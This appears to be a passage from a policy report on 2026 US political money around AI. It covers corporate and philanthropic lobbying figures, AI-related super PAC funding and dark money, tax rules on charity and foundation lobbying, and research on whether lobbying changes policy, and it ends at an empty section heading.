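
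Lobbying spending is easier to attribute to AI when a company does little else. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, adds up the lobbying disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

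The $37 million total may be somewhat too high. POGO reports a 23 per cent rise on the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, which add up to only $4.4 million. The difference may come from double counting. A company's own report should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports would count those fees twice.

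Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This total includes clients on every side, and it counts the whole fee on a filing even if AI was one of several subjects. It leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, who do much of the work, and advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying. For example, the firm Forbes Tate advises the defence company TurbineOne on how to talk about AI, but it isn't registered to lobby for the company, so the fees aren't disclosed.

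Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, gives a newer figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on the year before. That rise implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the fourth quarter. The two figures therefore can't be treated as one series, probably because the definition changed in between. Both suggest rapid growth, and more than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026.

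Some influence never appears in lobbying reports. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, has advised President Trump. Data centre companies have argued their case to the electricity grid regulator through a consultation process that lobbying data doesn't cover.

### What the advocacy groups report

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the largest pro-regulation team in Washington, so its filings are a natural comparison. The legislative tracking service Legis1 estimates that ARI has spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying since April 2024. ARI paid three outside firms a total of $980,000 and hired a fourth in January 2026. It has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against non-consensual intimate images, and on AI spending in the federal budget.

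ARI's total averages roughly $1.4 million a year over about two years. Anthropic spent more than that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending at about nine times ARI's average rate, and nearly all of their lobbying, unlike Meta's, presumably concerns AI in some way. The ratio slightly overstates the gap because it compares the companies' recent spending with an average that includes ARI's first months. It also leaves out other philanthropically funded groups, such as Encode and the CAIS Action Fund. Adding them would narrow the gap, but they would have to spend several times as much as ARI to close it.

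But the advocacy groups can afford good lobbyists. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Jeffrey Starr lists seven people who lobbied Congress that spring on subjects including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Two of them are former congressmen, and the others include former aides to Republican representatives and to the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer. They lobbied on bills including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Chip Security Act, and asked for funding for alignment research and for the government's AI standards centre. A few years ago it would have been hard to find anyone in Washington doing this work.

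Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, mostly for research, such as a $10 million grant towards an institute where leading mathematicians will work on AI safety. That total is far larger than POGO's $37 million, but the comparable corporate figure is what AI companies spend on research, which is vastly larger still. Some of the people who train on these research grants will end up in policy jobs, so the money has political effects, but it is not a lobbying budget.

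The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to Coefficient Giving and kept its old name, does some registered lobbying. It filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 spent with the firm Kyle House Group, as Legis1 also noted. The reports list no subject, and the lobbying may have had nothing to do with AI, since Coefficient Giving also works on global health and farm animal welfare. Even if it was all about AI and the two reports cover separate spending, a year at that rate would come to less than 0.1 per cent of the year's AI commitments.

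### Election money

The gap is smaller in elections and has been closing. The largest group on the industry side is Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Technology leaders including Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put $50 million into it by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The group copied the approach cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Sludge (2026) put the group's funds that month at $125 million, and said Meta had another $65 million for its own election spending.

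In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, Leading the Future's leaders, Vlasto and Moffat, call their side the "counterforce" to a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" across the states. Philanthropists make the same argument about industry, so calling a group a counterweight does little to settle which side is outnumbered. Someone at Leading the Future can point to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and someone at ARI can point to Meta's lobbying budget.

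Campaign Legal Center counts at least $180 million in industry donations, but that includes between $20 million and $40 million that Anthropic gave to the pro-regulation side. Without Anthropic's gifts, the total is about $140 million to $160 million, roughly three times the $48 million that Curi counted on the safety side.

But the industry's $180 million counts donations, some of them not yet spent, whereas the $48 million for safety counts only spending. Leading the Future still had more than $31 million at the end of June, and Curi reported in October that the groups in favour of faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The ratio of actual spending was therefore probably lower than three to one. Some of the safety spending was also probably paid for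 with Anthropic's money rather than by philanthropists.

These committees transfer money to each other, so adding up all their receipts would count some dollars twice. Public First (2026), a super PAC on the safety side, reported in its election filing that it raised $3.4 million in the second quarter and ended June with less than $500,000. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that it had sent most of the rest to an affiliated committee, and that Leading the Future had given $10 million each to two affiliates. *Election 2026* (2026), from the watchdog Tech Oversight, tracked 17 AI-related committees and put their combined fundraising at more than $237 million by mid-June, with $54 million spent.

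Some political giving falls outside all of these totals. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Innovation Council Action plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to back, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group is a 501(c)(4), so its finances are harder to see.

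| Figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying by companies** | | |
| 5,016 of 6,110 lobbyist–client pairings, 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Corporate clients whose federal filings mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres | Lobbying in the states; time spent on AI; which side the client took |
| $71.5 million, 2025 (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*) | All federal lobbying by Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, on every subject | Any way to separate AI from the rest |
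| $37 million since January 2024, $7.5 million of it in July–September 2026 (POGO) | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, including Anthropic's work for safety standards | Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and trade groups |
| Almost $130 million, 2025 (Bloomberg Government) | Lobbying firms' fees on AI-related filings, from clients on all sides | In-house lobbyists; advisers who don't register |
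| **Philanthropic money** | | |
| $2.81 million since April 2024 (Legis1) | Federal lobbying by ARI | Other pro-regulation groups; ARI's research |
| $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026, expected) (Coefficient Giving) | Grants for technical safety, security and building up the field | Almost all lobbying; other funders |
| **Election money, 2026 cycle** | | |
| Over $180 million (Campaign Legal Center) | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked groups, including Anthropic's | Gifts to groups without ties to the industry, such as MAGA Inc. |
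| $48 million to mid-October (Curi) | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | Money raised but not yet spent |
| Over $31 million at the end of June (Curi) | Leading the Future's unspent money | What it had already spent or passed to affiliates |

### Who else lobbies

Lawmakers also hear about AI from groups that are neither AI companies nor philanthropists' grantees, which weakens the donors' premise. The music business is the clearest example, because it funds its own lobbying and spends about as much as some AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, a sum that Bloomberg Government compares to Nvidia's. The composers' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Both want to stop AI companies from weakening copyright. The record labels association's chief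 executive, Mitch Glazier, says the Trump administration moved a long way on their issues between May and December 2025.

Olson's theory predicts this. A few large rights holders each have enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist, while an unknown singer does not. The labels' lobbying gives the singer some protection, but only where both want the same thing.

Unions also have their own money, so the AFL-CIO could lobby on AI without Omidyar Network's grant, although the grant lets it do more. Neighbours of planned data centres have organised too, in both Republican and Democratic districts. They are a small group with a lot to lose, so they don't need wealthy donors to mobilise them.

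Civil-rights groups also lobby on AI, but with small budgets. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, republished from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 774 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works on biased algorithms and surveillance, reported $1.8 million in lobbying on all subjects, and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund reported $50,000. OpenSecrets says most such groups spend in the low six figures or less. By comparison, Lockheed Martin reported $15.7 million. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law pressed for an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, and the NAACP lobbied on AI and fair housing.

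Public Citizen, a consumer group, sent an advocate to testify to a House committee in December 2025 about AI in finance. Child-safety groups lobby too, as Common Sense Media did for its two California bills.

Many of these organisations, including Common Sense Media, also take donors' money, and most of the citizen groups in Walker's survey had needed a patron to start. Their existence therefore doesn't show that the interests they represent would have lobbyists if all donors stopped giving. It does undermine any one donor's claim that nobody would speak for those interests without its money, because the groups' funders are a wide range of foundations and individuals who don't agree with one another.

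State officials are different because they have public budgets and their own reason to resist federal preemption, which would take away their power. Legis1 counts 38 states that passed AI laws in 2025, and Congress twice declined to override such laws that year. Also that year, 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, signed a letter against a federal ban on state AI rules. ARI helped to organise it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2026). The lawmakers were elected and could have declined to sign, so it would be unfair to call the letter a product of philanthropy. But without a paid organiser, it might have had fewer signatures or arrived too late to matter.

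### Companies that ask for rules

The industry has more money than supporters of AI regulation, but not all of the money opposes regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but a week earlier Curi had reported $48 million of spending in support of regulation. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

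Anthropic's increased lobbying has done more than any other change since 2023 to weaken the view that companies are on one side and philanthropists on the other. The company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In 2023, its first year of lobbying, it spent only $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

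Anthropic's lobbying shouldn't all be classed as either for or against regulation, though. The company belongs, with OpenAI, to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies for companies that build and use data centres. A firm can want strict rules on testing dangerous models and lenient rules on where to put its servers.

ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that political groups with industry backers also disagree about how government should oversee AI, and that the disagreement was already affecting their advertisements. This makes it harder for philanthropists to argue that, without them, lawmakers would hear only one corporate message. But it doesn't make Anthropic a substitute for them, because a company that asks for regulation will usually ask for rules it can accept, and it can change its mind when its interests change.

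### One lobbying firm, two clients

One practical objection to the idea of a counterweight is that both sides sometimes hire the same people. Tanglis and O'Grady found that companies, trade associations and non-profits often use the same lobbyists. The Alpine Group, for instance, represents both Palantir, which builds AI software for armies and police forces, and the record labels' association. Its chief executive, Keenan Austin Reed, told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now."

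If a donor hires a lobbying firm that also works for an AI company, the firm has a reason not to push too hard. The AI company may be the bigger client, and it will probably still be a client after the donor has moved on to another cause. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists provide legislators' offices with knowledge and hours of work. An office could get less of both from a lobbyist who has to avoid annoying another client.

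How often this happens is unclear. Palantir and the record labels want different things from AI policy, but they are not natural opponents on most bills, so a firm can usually work for both without arguing for and against the same clause. A firm that did argue both sides would soon struggle to keep either client. A charity or 501(c)(4) can also avoid the problem by employing its own lobbyists. ARI employs its own and also hires outside firms, with about a third of its reported lobbying money going to the three outside firms.

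The objection is a bigger problem for the statistics. A lobbyist with ten clients is counted ten times among the 6,110 pairings, which don't measure how much effort each client got. A philanthropist's $240,000 contract may buy a junior associate and a monthly call, or it may buy an introduction to the right aide.

### Where "no other actor" is true

Whether philanthropists are filling a gap depends on the interest being represented. On copyright they clearly aren't, and on jobs they are adding to what unions already do. People living near data centres were campaigning about them before philanthropists were. Children and victims of biased algorithms also have advocates, but these have small budgets and rely on donors, so both groups would be much less well represented without philanthropic money.

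The claim is strongest for catastrophic AI risk, since even groups that mention that risk tend to lobby on other things. *Generative Influence* opens with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, warning that humanity may be a passing phase. But its recommendations to Congress are about keeping state laws in force, writing rules for particular industries, strengthening regulators, protecting workers and children, and keeping taxpayers out of speculative AI finance. These are reasonable demands for a consumer group, but none is specifically about losing control of an AI system. The record labels and hospitals have even less reason to lobby on that problem.

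The claim was probably truest in 2023 and 2024. Before then, companies did little lobbying on AI that needed countering, and the number of AI lobbyists had been flat for years. That number rose by two thirds in 2023 alone, and most of the newcomers told Congress not to worry. Anthropic had barely started to lobby, and the professional safety groups were new and tiny. Academics testified and signed open letters, but hardly anyone outside industry was paid to follow a bill from one committee to the next. A donor who said at the time that lawmakers would otherwise hear about the worst risks only from companies was exaggerating only slightly.

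By late 2026 a donor can't honestly say the same. Anthropic is spending on lobbying at a rate of about $8 million a year, and safety standards are one of its main subjects. AI workers fund political campaigns, and members of Congress can hear about superintelligence from two of their former colleagues. Still, hardly anyone lobbies full-time on catastrophic risk without money from philanthropists or people with a stake in an AI company. The philanthropists' lobbyists may still be the only ones in favour of some proposals, such as a rule that Anthropic would dislike as much as OpenAI would.

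## What may a foundation or donor legally pay for, and what must be disclosed?

American tax law treats the same lobbying differently depending on who pays for it. Generally, the bigger the tax break on a gift, the less lobbying it can fund. But the rules allow more lobbying than many funders assume, and the public learns much more about the lobbyists than about the donors.

### How much a charity may lobby

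By default, a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including the hours staff and volunteers spend on it, rather than by a fixed limit. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

A charity can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the "expenditure test" in section 501(h) of the tax code, which replaces the vague standard with a spending limit. It only has to file a short form at some point in the tax year. The limit depends on what the charity spends each year on its exempt purposes, including lobbying. This is the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*:

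| Charity's yearly spending | Limit on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $4 million a year may spend up to $350,000 of it on lobbying. That limit is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 per cent of the remaining $2.5 million, which is $125,000. Only a quarter of the limit, $87,500, may go on grass roots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public about a bill. Under the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, asking the charity's own members to contact their legislators counts as direct lobbying, so groups with real members can spend more on such appeals.

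A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. If the $4 million charity spent $200,000 on lobbying, including $120,000 on public appeals, it would be well within the overall limit but $32,500 over the limit on public appeals, and would owe $8,125. It would lose its exemption only if it lobbied too much over a four-year period.

Under the $1 million cap, a charity with a budget of $170 million may spend no more on lobbying than one with a budget of $17 million. Congress set the cap in 1976, and *Lobbying* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, still gives that figure. Splitting a large charity in two doesn't raise the limit if one half controls the other's decisions on legislation, because the law then treats them as a single organisation.

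Many AI groups spend too little on lobbying for the cap to constrain them. The CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, which a charity with a $4 million annual budget could have spent within its limit. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spends an average of about $1.4 million a year, more than any charity using the expenditure test could spend without paying the tax. The comparison is rough because these totals come from lobbying disclosures, which use a different definition of lobbying from the tax code.

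### What doesn't count

For tax purposes, a charity lobbies directly only if it gives legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation. So it can tell a senator that AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon, and that Congress ought to be worried, without using up any of its lobbying allowance. This is true even if a bill on the subject is pending, as long as the charity doesn't discuss the bill's merits. A message to the public counts as grass roots lobbying only if it gives a view on specific legislation and, usually, includes a call to action.

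Pressing executive officials about regulations doesn't count as lobbying either. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter answering a charity's questions that even private foundations may do it.

Another exception covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which can take a side as long as it lays out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. In one of the Treasury's examples, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a study may conclude that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that the Senate should pass a bill to ban it. It may even name the undecided senators, but it becomes lobbying if it also tells readers to write to them. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary evidence doesn't qualify for the exception. Nor does a pair of television programmes, one for each side, if the foundation airs one at 8 p.m.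 on a Thursday and the other at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

Advice to a legislature is also exempt, but only if a committee or the whole body asks for it in writing. A written request from a single senator isn't enough, so briefing an individual office on the merits of a particular bill will usually count as lobbying.

A think tank can publish a balanced study recommending an AI bill, and lobbyists can later show it to legislators without making the cost of the study a lobbying expense. The regulation is stricter about appeals to the public. If a group writes a report mainly for a campaign and mails it with a letter asking people to contact legislators, the costs of the report and the mailing both count as lobbying expenses. But if the group has already sent the report to universities and newspapers, on the scale normal for such research, only the cost of the mailing counts.

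A charity can therefore report very little lobbying while putting most of its effort into changing the law.

### What a private foundation may fund

Private foundations get no lobbying allowance. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, a foundation owes tax on money it spends to influence legislation or a specific election, and its managers may owe tax as well. But a foundation may give money to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. Earmarking means agreeing, orally or in writing, that the charity will use the grant to lobby.

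The simplest way for a foundation to fund a charity that lobbies is a general support grant, which the charity may use for anything within its purposes. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* describes a charity that tells a foundation it does some lobbying on mental health law. The foundation gives it general support and owes no tax, even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying. The charity decides whether to lobby with the money, and its own lobbying limit still applies.

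Under the rule in the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may give a specific project no more each year than the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. Suppose a charity plans a $500,000 project on reporting AI accidents, with $100,000 of that year's budget for lobbying. A foundation may give the project up to $400,000 that year. If it gave $450,000, it would owe tax on $50,000.

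The $400,000 limit applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could each give $250,000 and together fund the whole project, including its lobbying, without either owing tax. According to the IRS letter, a foundation doesn't need to concern itself with where the rest of the money comes from. In practice, the rule prevents a foundation from being a project's only funder, according to Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide for non-profits.

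Foundations can rely on the charity's budget unless they have reason to doubt it. In one of the Treasury's examples, a charity budgets $50,000 a year for lobbying out of a $100,000 project, and a foundation gives $40,000. The foundation later learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax for the first year. But if it gives another $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second grant is taxable.

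Many foundations ban lobbying in their project grants to be safe, although Alliance for Justice explains that they don't have to. As a result, less foundation money is available for lobbying than the law allows.

A foundation can also give to a 501(c)(4), but it must forbid the group to lobby with the money and make reasonable efforts to ensure that the group complies. The foundation therefore cannot give unrestricted support. Open Philanthropy's $3 million in general support to ARI could have paid for lobbying only if the money came from somewhere other than a private foundation.

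### What donors give up to fund a 501(c)(4)

Donors who want to fund direct lobbying can give their own money to a 501(c)(4), which has no lobbying limit. It may also take part in election campaigns, though the Congressional Research Service (2010) notes that this must not be its primary activity.

The donor pays for this flexibility by losing the charitable deduction. Since the start of 2026, the deduction has saved the richest donors at most 35 cents in federal tax for each dollar they deduct, and nobody can deduct gifts worth up to 0.5 per cent of their income. Consider someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity. The first $25,000 earns no deduction, and the other $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift really costs $658,750. For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). (The sums come out differently for gifts of shares,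 which matters to donors whose wealth is mostly in technology companies.)

The smaller gift can still pay for more lobbying. A 501(c)(4) could spend all $658,750 on lobbying, whereas the charity with the $4 million budget is limited to spending less than 9 per cent of it that way.

Some advocates of more political giving add that 501(c)(4) money is much scarcer in AI safety than charitable money, so each dollar does more good. They point out that private foundations can't pay for these groups' lobbying, and that employers' matching schemes and donor-advised funds, which hold money already given to charity, mostly support charities. The estimate that under 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy also suggests that 501(c)(4) money is scarce.

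Tax status may not be the main cause of the shortage. Some charities that campaign publicly on AI risk are also short of money, although foundations are free to support them, which suggests that many large funders don't like paying for advocacy. The claim also no longer fits some groups. Public First Action said in mid-2026 that it had raised $80 million, several times the estimate for a year of direct advocacy by the entire field. The claim is more plausible for small lobbying groups that stay out of elections.

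### What the public can see

Three sets of public records cover this money, and each leaves out something different.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports on federal lobbying. They list individual lobbyists and give spending only to the nearest $10,000, as ProPublica notes. Arnold & Porter's *A Taxing Choice* (1996), written soon after Congress passed the Act, explains that the law covers contacts with executive officials, which the tax limits do not. However, a person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact and spend over 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying, so the head of a think tank who sees a senator twice a year won't appear. The reports also list the lobbyist's client, but not the client's funders.

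Non-profits also file an annual tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It gives their income, top salaries, lobbying costs and grants to other organisations. The public copy leaves out donors' names unless the filer is a private foundation, which must also list its grants. So a foundation's grant to a 501(c)(4) is visible on the foundation's return, while an individual's gift may not appear in any public record. A group whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November, so some of the returns covering the 2026 midterms may not appear until late 2027.

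Super PACs must name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission, but they can sometimes wait until after people vote. *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico count of more than $48 million spent on that year's congressional primaries by super PACs that didn't have to name their donors until afterwards. That figure covers every cause, not just AI.

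The named donor can also be another organisation. If it is a 501(c)(4), the filing usually doesn't show who funded it. Election spending from undisclosed donors is usually called "dark money". In November 2026 a watchdog filed a complaint about a non-profit that had supplied at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs within weeks of being set up, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

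### Public First Action's unnamed donors

The clearest example of undisclosed funding among supporters of AI regulation is Public First Action, which funds three super PACs. In spring 2026, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money the group had given them came from unnamed donors. The group's only known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. The group declined to name them.

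The sum has since grown a great deal. These are the three committees' receipts up to the end of September 2026, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its companion page, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026):

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (supports Democrats) | $15.40 million | $20.74 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC (supports Republicans) | $7.94 million | $8.41 million |
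| Public First | $1.00 million | $4.91 million |

Public First Action supplied about $24.3 million, roughly 80 per cent of what the committees raised, excluding transfers between them. Anthropic gave the group another $20 million in July, but *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (CFi.CN, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the money couldn't go towards any federal, state or local election.

These conditions probably matter less than they seem to. Anthropic's $40 million can pay for lobbying, staff and research, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections. The $40 million also helps Public First Action show that campaigning isn't its primary activity.

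Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Voters could look up that most of the PAC's money came from Public First Action, but not whether that group's donors were philanthropists, AI company employees or investors with something to gain.

By contrast, people who gave straight to the super PACs, such as Anthropic's chief executive, appear by name with their employers in Transformer's tracker.

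One of the named donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, told Transformer that routing money through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard", and he is right. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting* (2026) found that the main congressional super PACs of both parties take money from affiliated groups that don't disclose their donors. But Transformer mostly criticized Public First Action for inconsistency, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue and accuses its opponents of hiding their aims.

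Transformer accepts that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, since openness about AI models helps outsiders judge how dangerous they are, while openness about campaign money helps prevent corruption. A group can consistently want the first without campaigning for the second. Still, if the public needs information to check on powerful companies, it is hard to see why it needs less to check on the people paying for election advertisements.

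An employee of an AI company may also have a practical reason to donate anonymously, since they might not want their employer to know they are funding a campaign to regulate it. That worry is reasonable, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given to the Public First committee under their own names.

### Is the other side more open?

Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, was more transparent in Transformer's comparison. It had named all of its donors and took nothing from a dark money group. It does fund one, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that promotes the federal rules OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer and almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name. But because that money flows out of the super PAC, voters can still see who paid for the super PAC's advertisements, which they often can't do with Public First Action.

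The disclosure still had gaps. Government contractors may not give to super PACs, but Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. OpenAI could say it was staying out of the midterms even though its president was one of the biggest donors to the industry's side.

By the end of October, The Intercept had reported that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks FEC disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment. On present evidence, neither network is fully open about its money, though only Public First Action has paid for most of its super PACs' work with money from unnamed donors.

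### Proposals for more disclosure

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the requirement that super PACs act independently of candidates. It also wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, which would mean overturning the legal framework that followed the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*. Stronger disclosure rules are a more modest request, because Congress could enact them through an ordinary law.

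It hasn't done so, and Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) blames this for the secrecy of both 501(c)(4) groups and business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta and Microsoft. A law that covered only 501(c)(4)s would leave much of the industry's money hidden and put groups like Public First Action at a disadvantage.

The obvious reform for Public First Action is to require any non-profit that funds a super PAC to name the donors behind the transfer. But when a group keeps all its money in one account, it is hard to decide whose money was transferred. The group could say that its election spending came from donors who don't mind publicity, and that the other donors paid for things like office rent. Naming every large donor would prevent this, but it would also expose people who gave only for research or lobbying. Lawmakers could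 reduce the problem by letting groups keep election money in a separate account and name only the donors to that account. They could also require super PACs to report their donors before a primary, while voters can still use the information.

None of these changes would reveal who pays for lobbying by a group that stays out of elections. Congress would have to require lobbying reports to name the client's main funders as well as the client. Until then, each group decides whether to name its funders, and some, including ARI, already publish lists of their supporters.

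## Does the funded lobbying change policy?

Groups funded by philanthropists have campaigned successfully for two state laws on the largest AI models and helped stop Congress from overriding such laws. They have not persuaded Congress to pass a federal safety law. The effect of the funding is hard to judge because other people usually wanted the same result and opponents were spending money too. Research on lobbying in general suggests expecting only a small effect.

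### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The best-known study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. Famous fights are a poor guide to everyday lobbying, so the researchers picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to busier organisations, and asked what each had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years under Presidents Clinton and Bush.

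Policy didn't change on about 60 per cent of the issues. Resources such as lobbying budgets and campaign contributions explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between winning and losing. This is partly because rich organisations often oppose each other, each with smaller groups as allies, so the two sides' resources tend to be more even than a list of the biggest spenders suggests. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights, so wealthy interests may already have much of what they want.

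The side defending existing policy had a large advantage. It wins if a bill fails in committee, fails in either chamber or is vetoed, while its opponents have to get the bill through every stage.

Neither the companies' bigger budgets nor the AI donors' spending guarantees a win. The study also provides little evidence about the situation the donors describe, in which an interest goes from having no lobbyists to having a few. A first lobbyist could matter far more than a fiftieth, even if the overall link between money and results is weak.

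### Tobacco and health insurance

Holden Karnofsky consulted Baumgartner, among other experts, when he tried to find out whether philanthropists get good value from policy work. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he counted any policy change caused by the money as a success, whether or not the change did any good. Even on that generous definition, he found no systematic research covering many efforts, and he thought a reasonable answer might take an enormous, long-term project.

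He did find plausible cases. One is the health insurance reform that Congress passed in 2010. Foundations and other advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing for it over decades, during which they suffered a conspicuous defeat in the early 1990s. They paid for research, coalitions and local campaigns.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. Its own evaluation estimated that there were between 5.3 million and 14.2 million fewer smokers as a result. Karnofsky used a round figure of 10 million, which gives a cost of $70 for each person who stopped or never started. The evaluation's range gives a cost of about $49 to $132. These calculations all assume that the foundation deserves full credit for the reduction. If it deserved a tenth of the credit, the $70 would become $700. Karnofsky hadn't checked the estimates and offered his calculation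 only to illustrate what such claims imply.

The tobacco programme had reached about $20 million a year by 1993 but made little progress toward its goals until after 1996. Direct advocacy on AI safety received roughly the same amount in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and most of the groups were less than three years old. A short list of victories is therefore weak evidence that the lobbying doesn't work.

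Karnofsky was optimistic anyway because relatively little money is spent on politics. When he wrote, all reported lobbying in the United States cost about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the National Institutes of Health spent on research. A donor can therefore become a big player for less money in politics than in medicine, but Baumgartner's results give some reason to doubt that big players get their way.

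### What groups tell regulators

Lobbyists may have more influence over the details of a law than over whether it passes. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and anyone can submit one. If companies used this process to overwhelm officials with technical material, groups with other interests could help by supplying evidence.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited between nine and ten. Universities were especially likely to cite research, and civil society groups cited more sources of every kind.

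This counts against the idea that companies dominate the process by supplying more evidence, and it fits the claim that citizen groups rely on credible research for their influence. But citations can be poor, and the civil society category includes groups with no philanthropic funding. The study also excluded proposals that led to no government response, along with most very short comments and mass mailings.

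Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to regulators but did not measure how regulators responded. The earlier research they review is less encouraging for charities. Agencies do respond to comments, but some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. Another study, which examined 854 rules, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment mainly to show a court that it considered it.

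### California's veto and California's law

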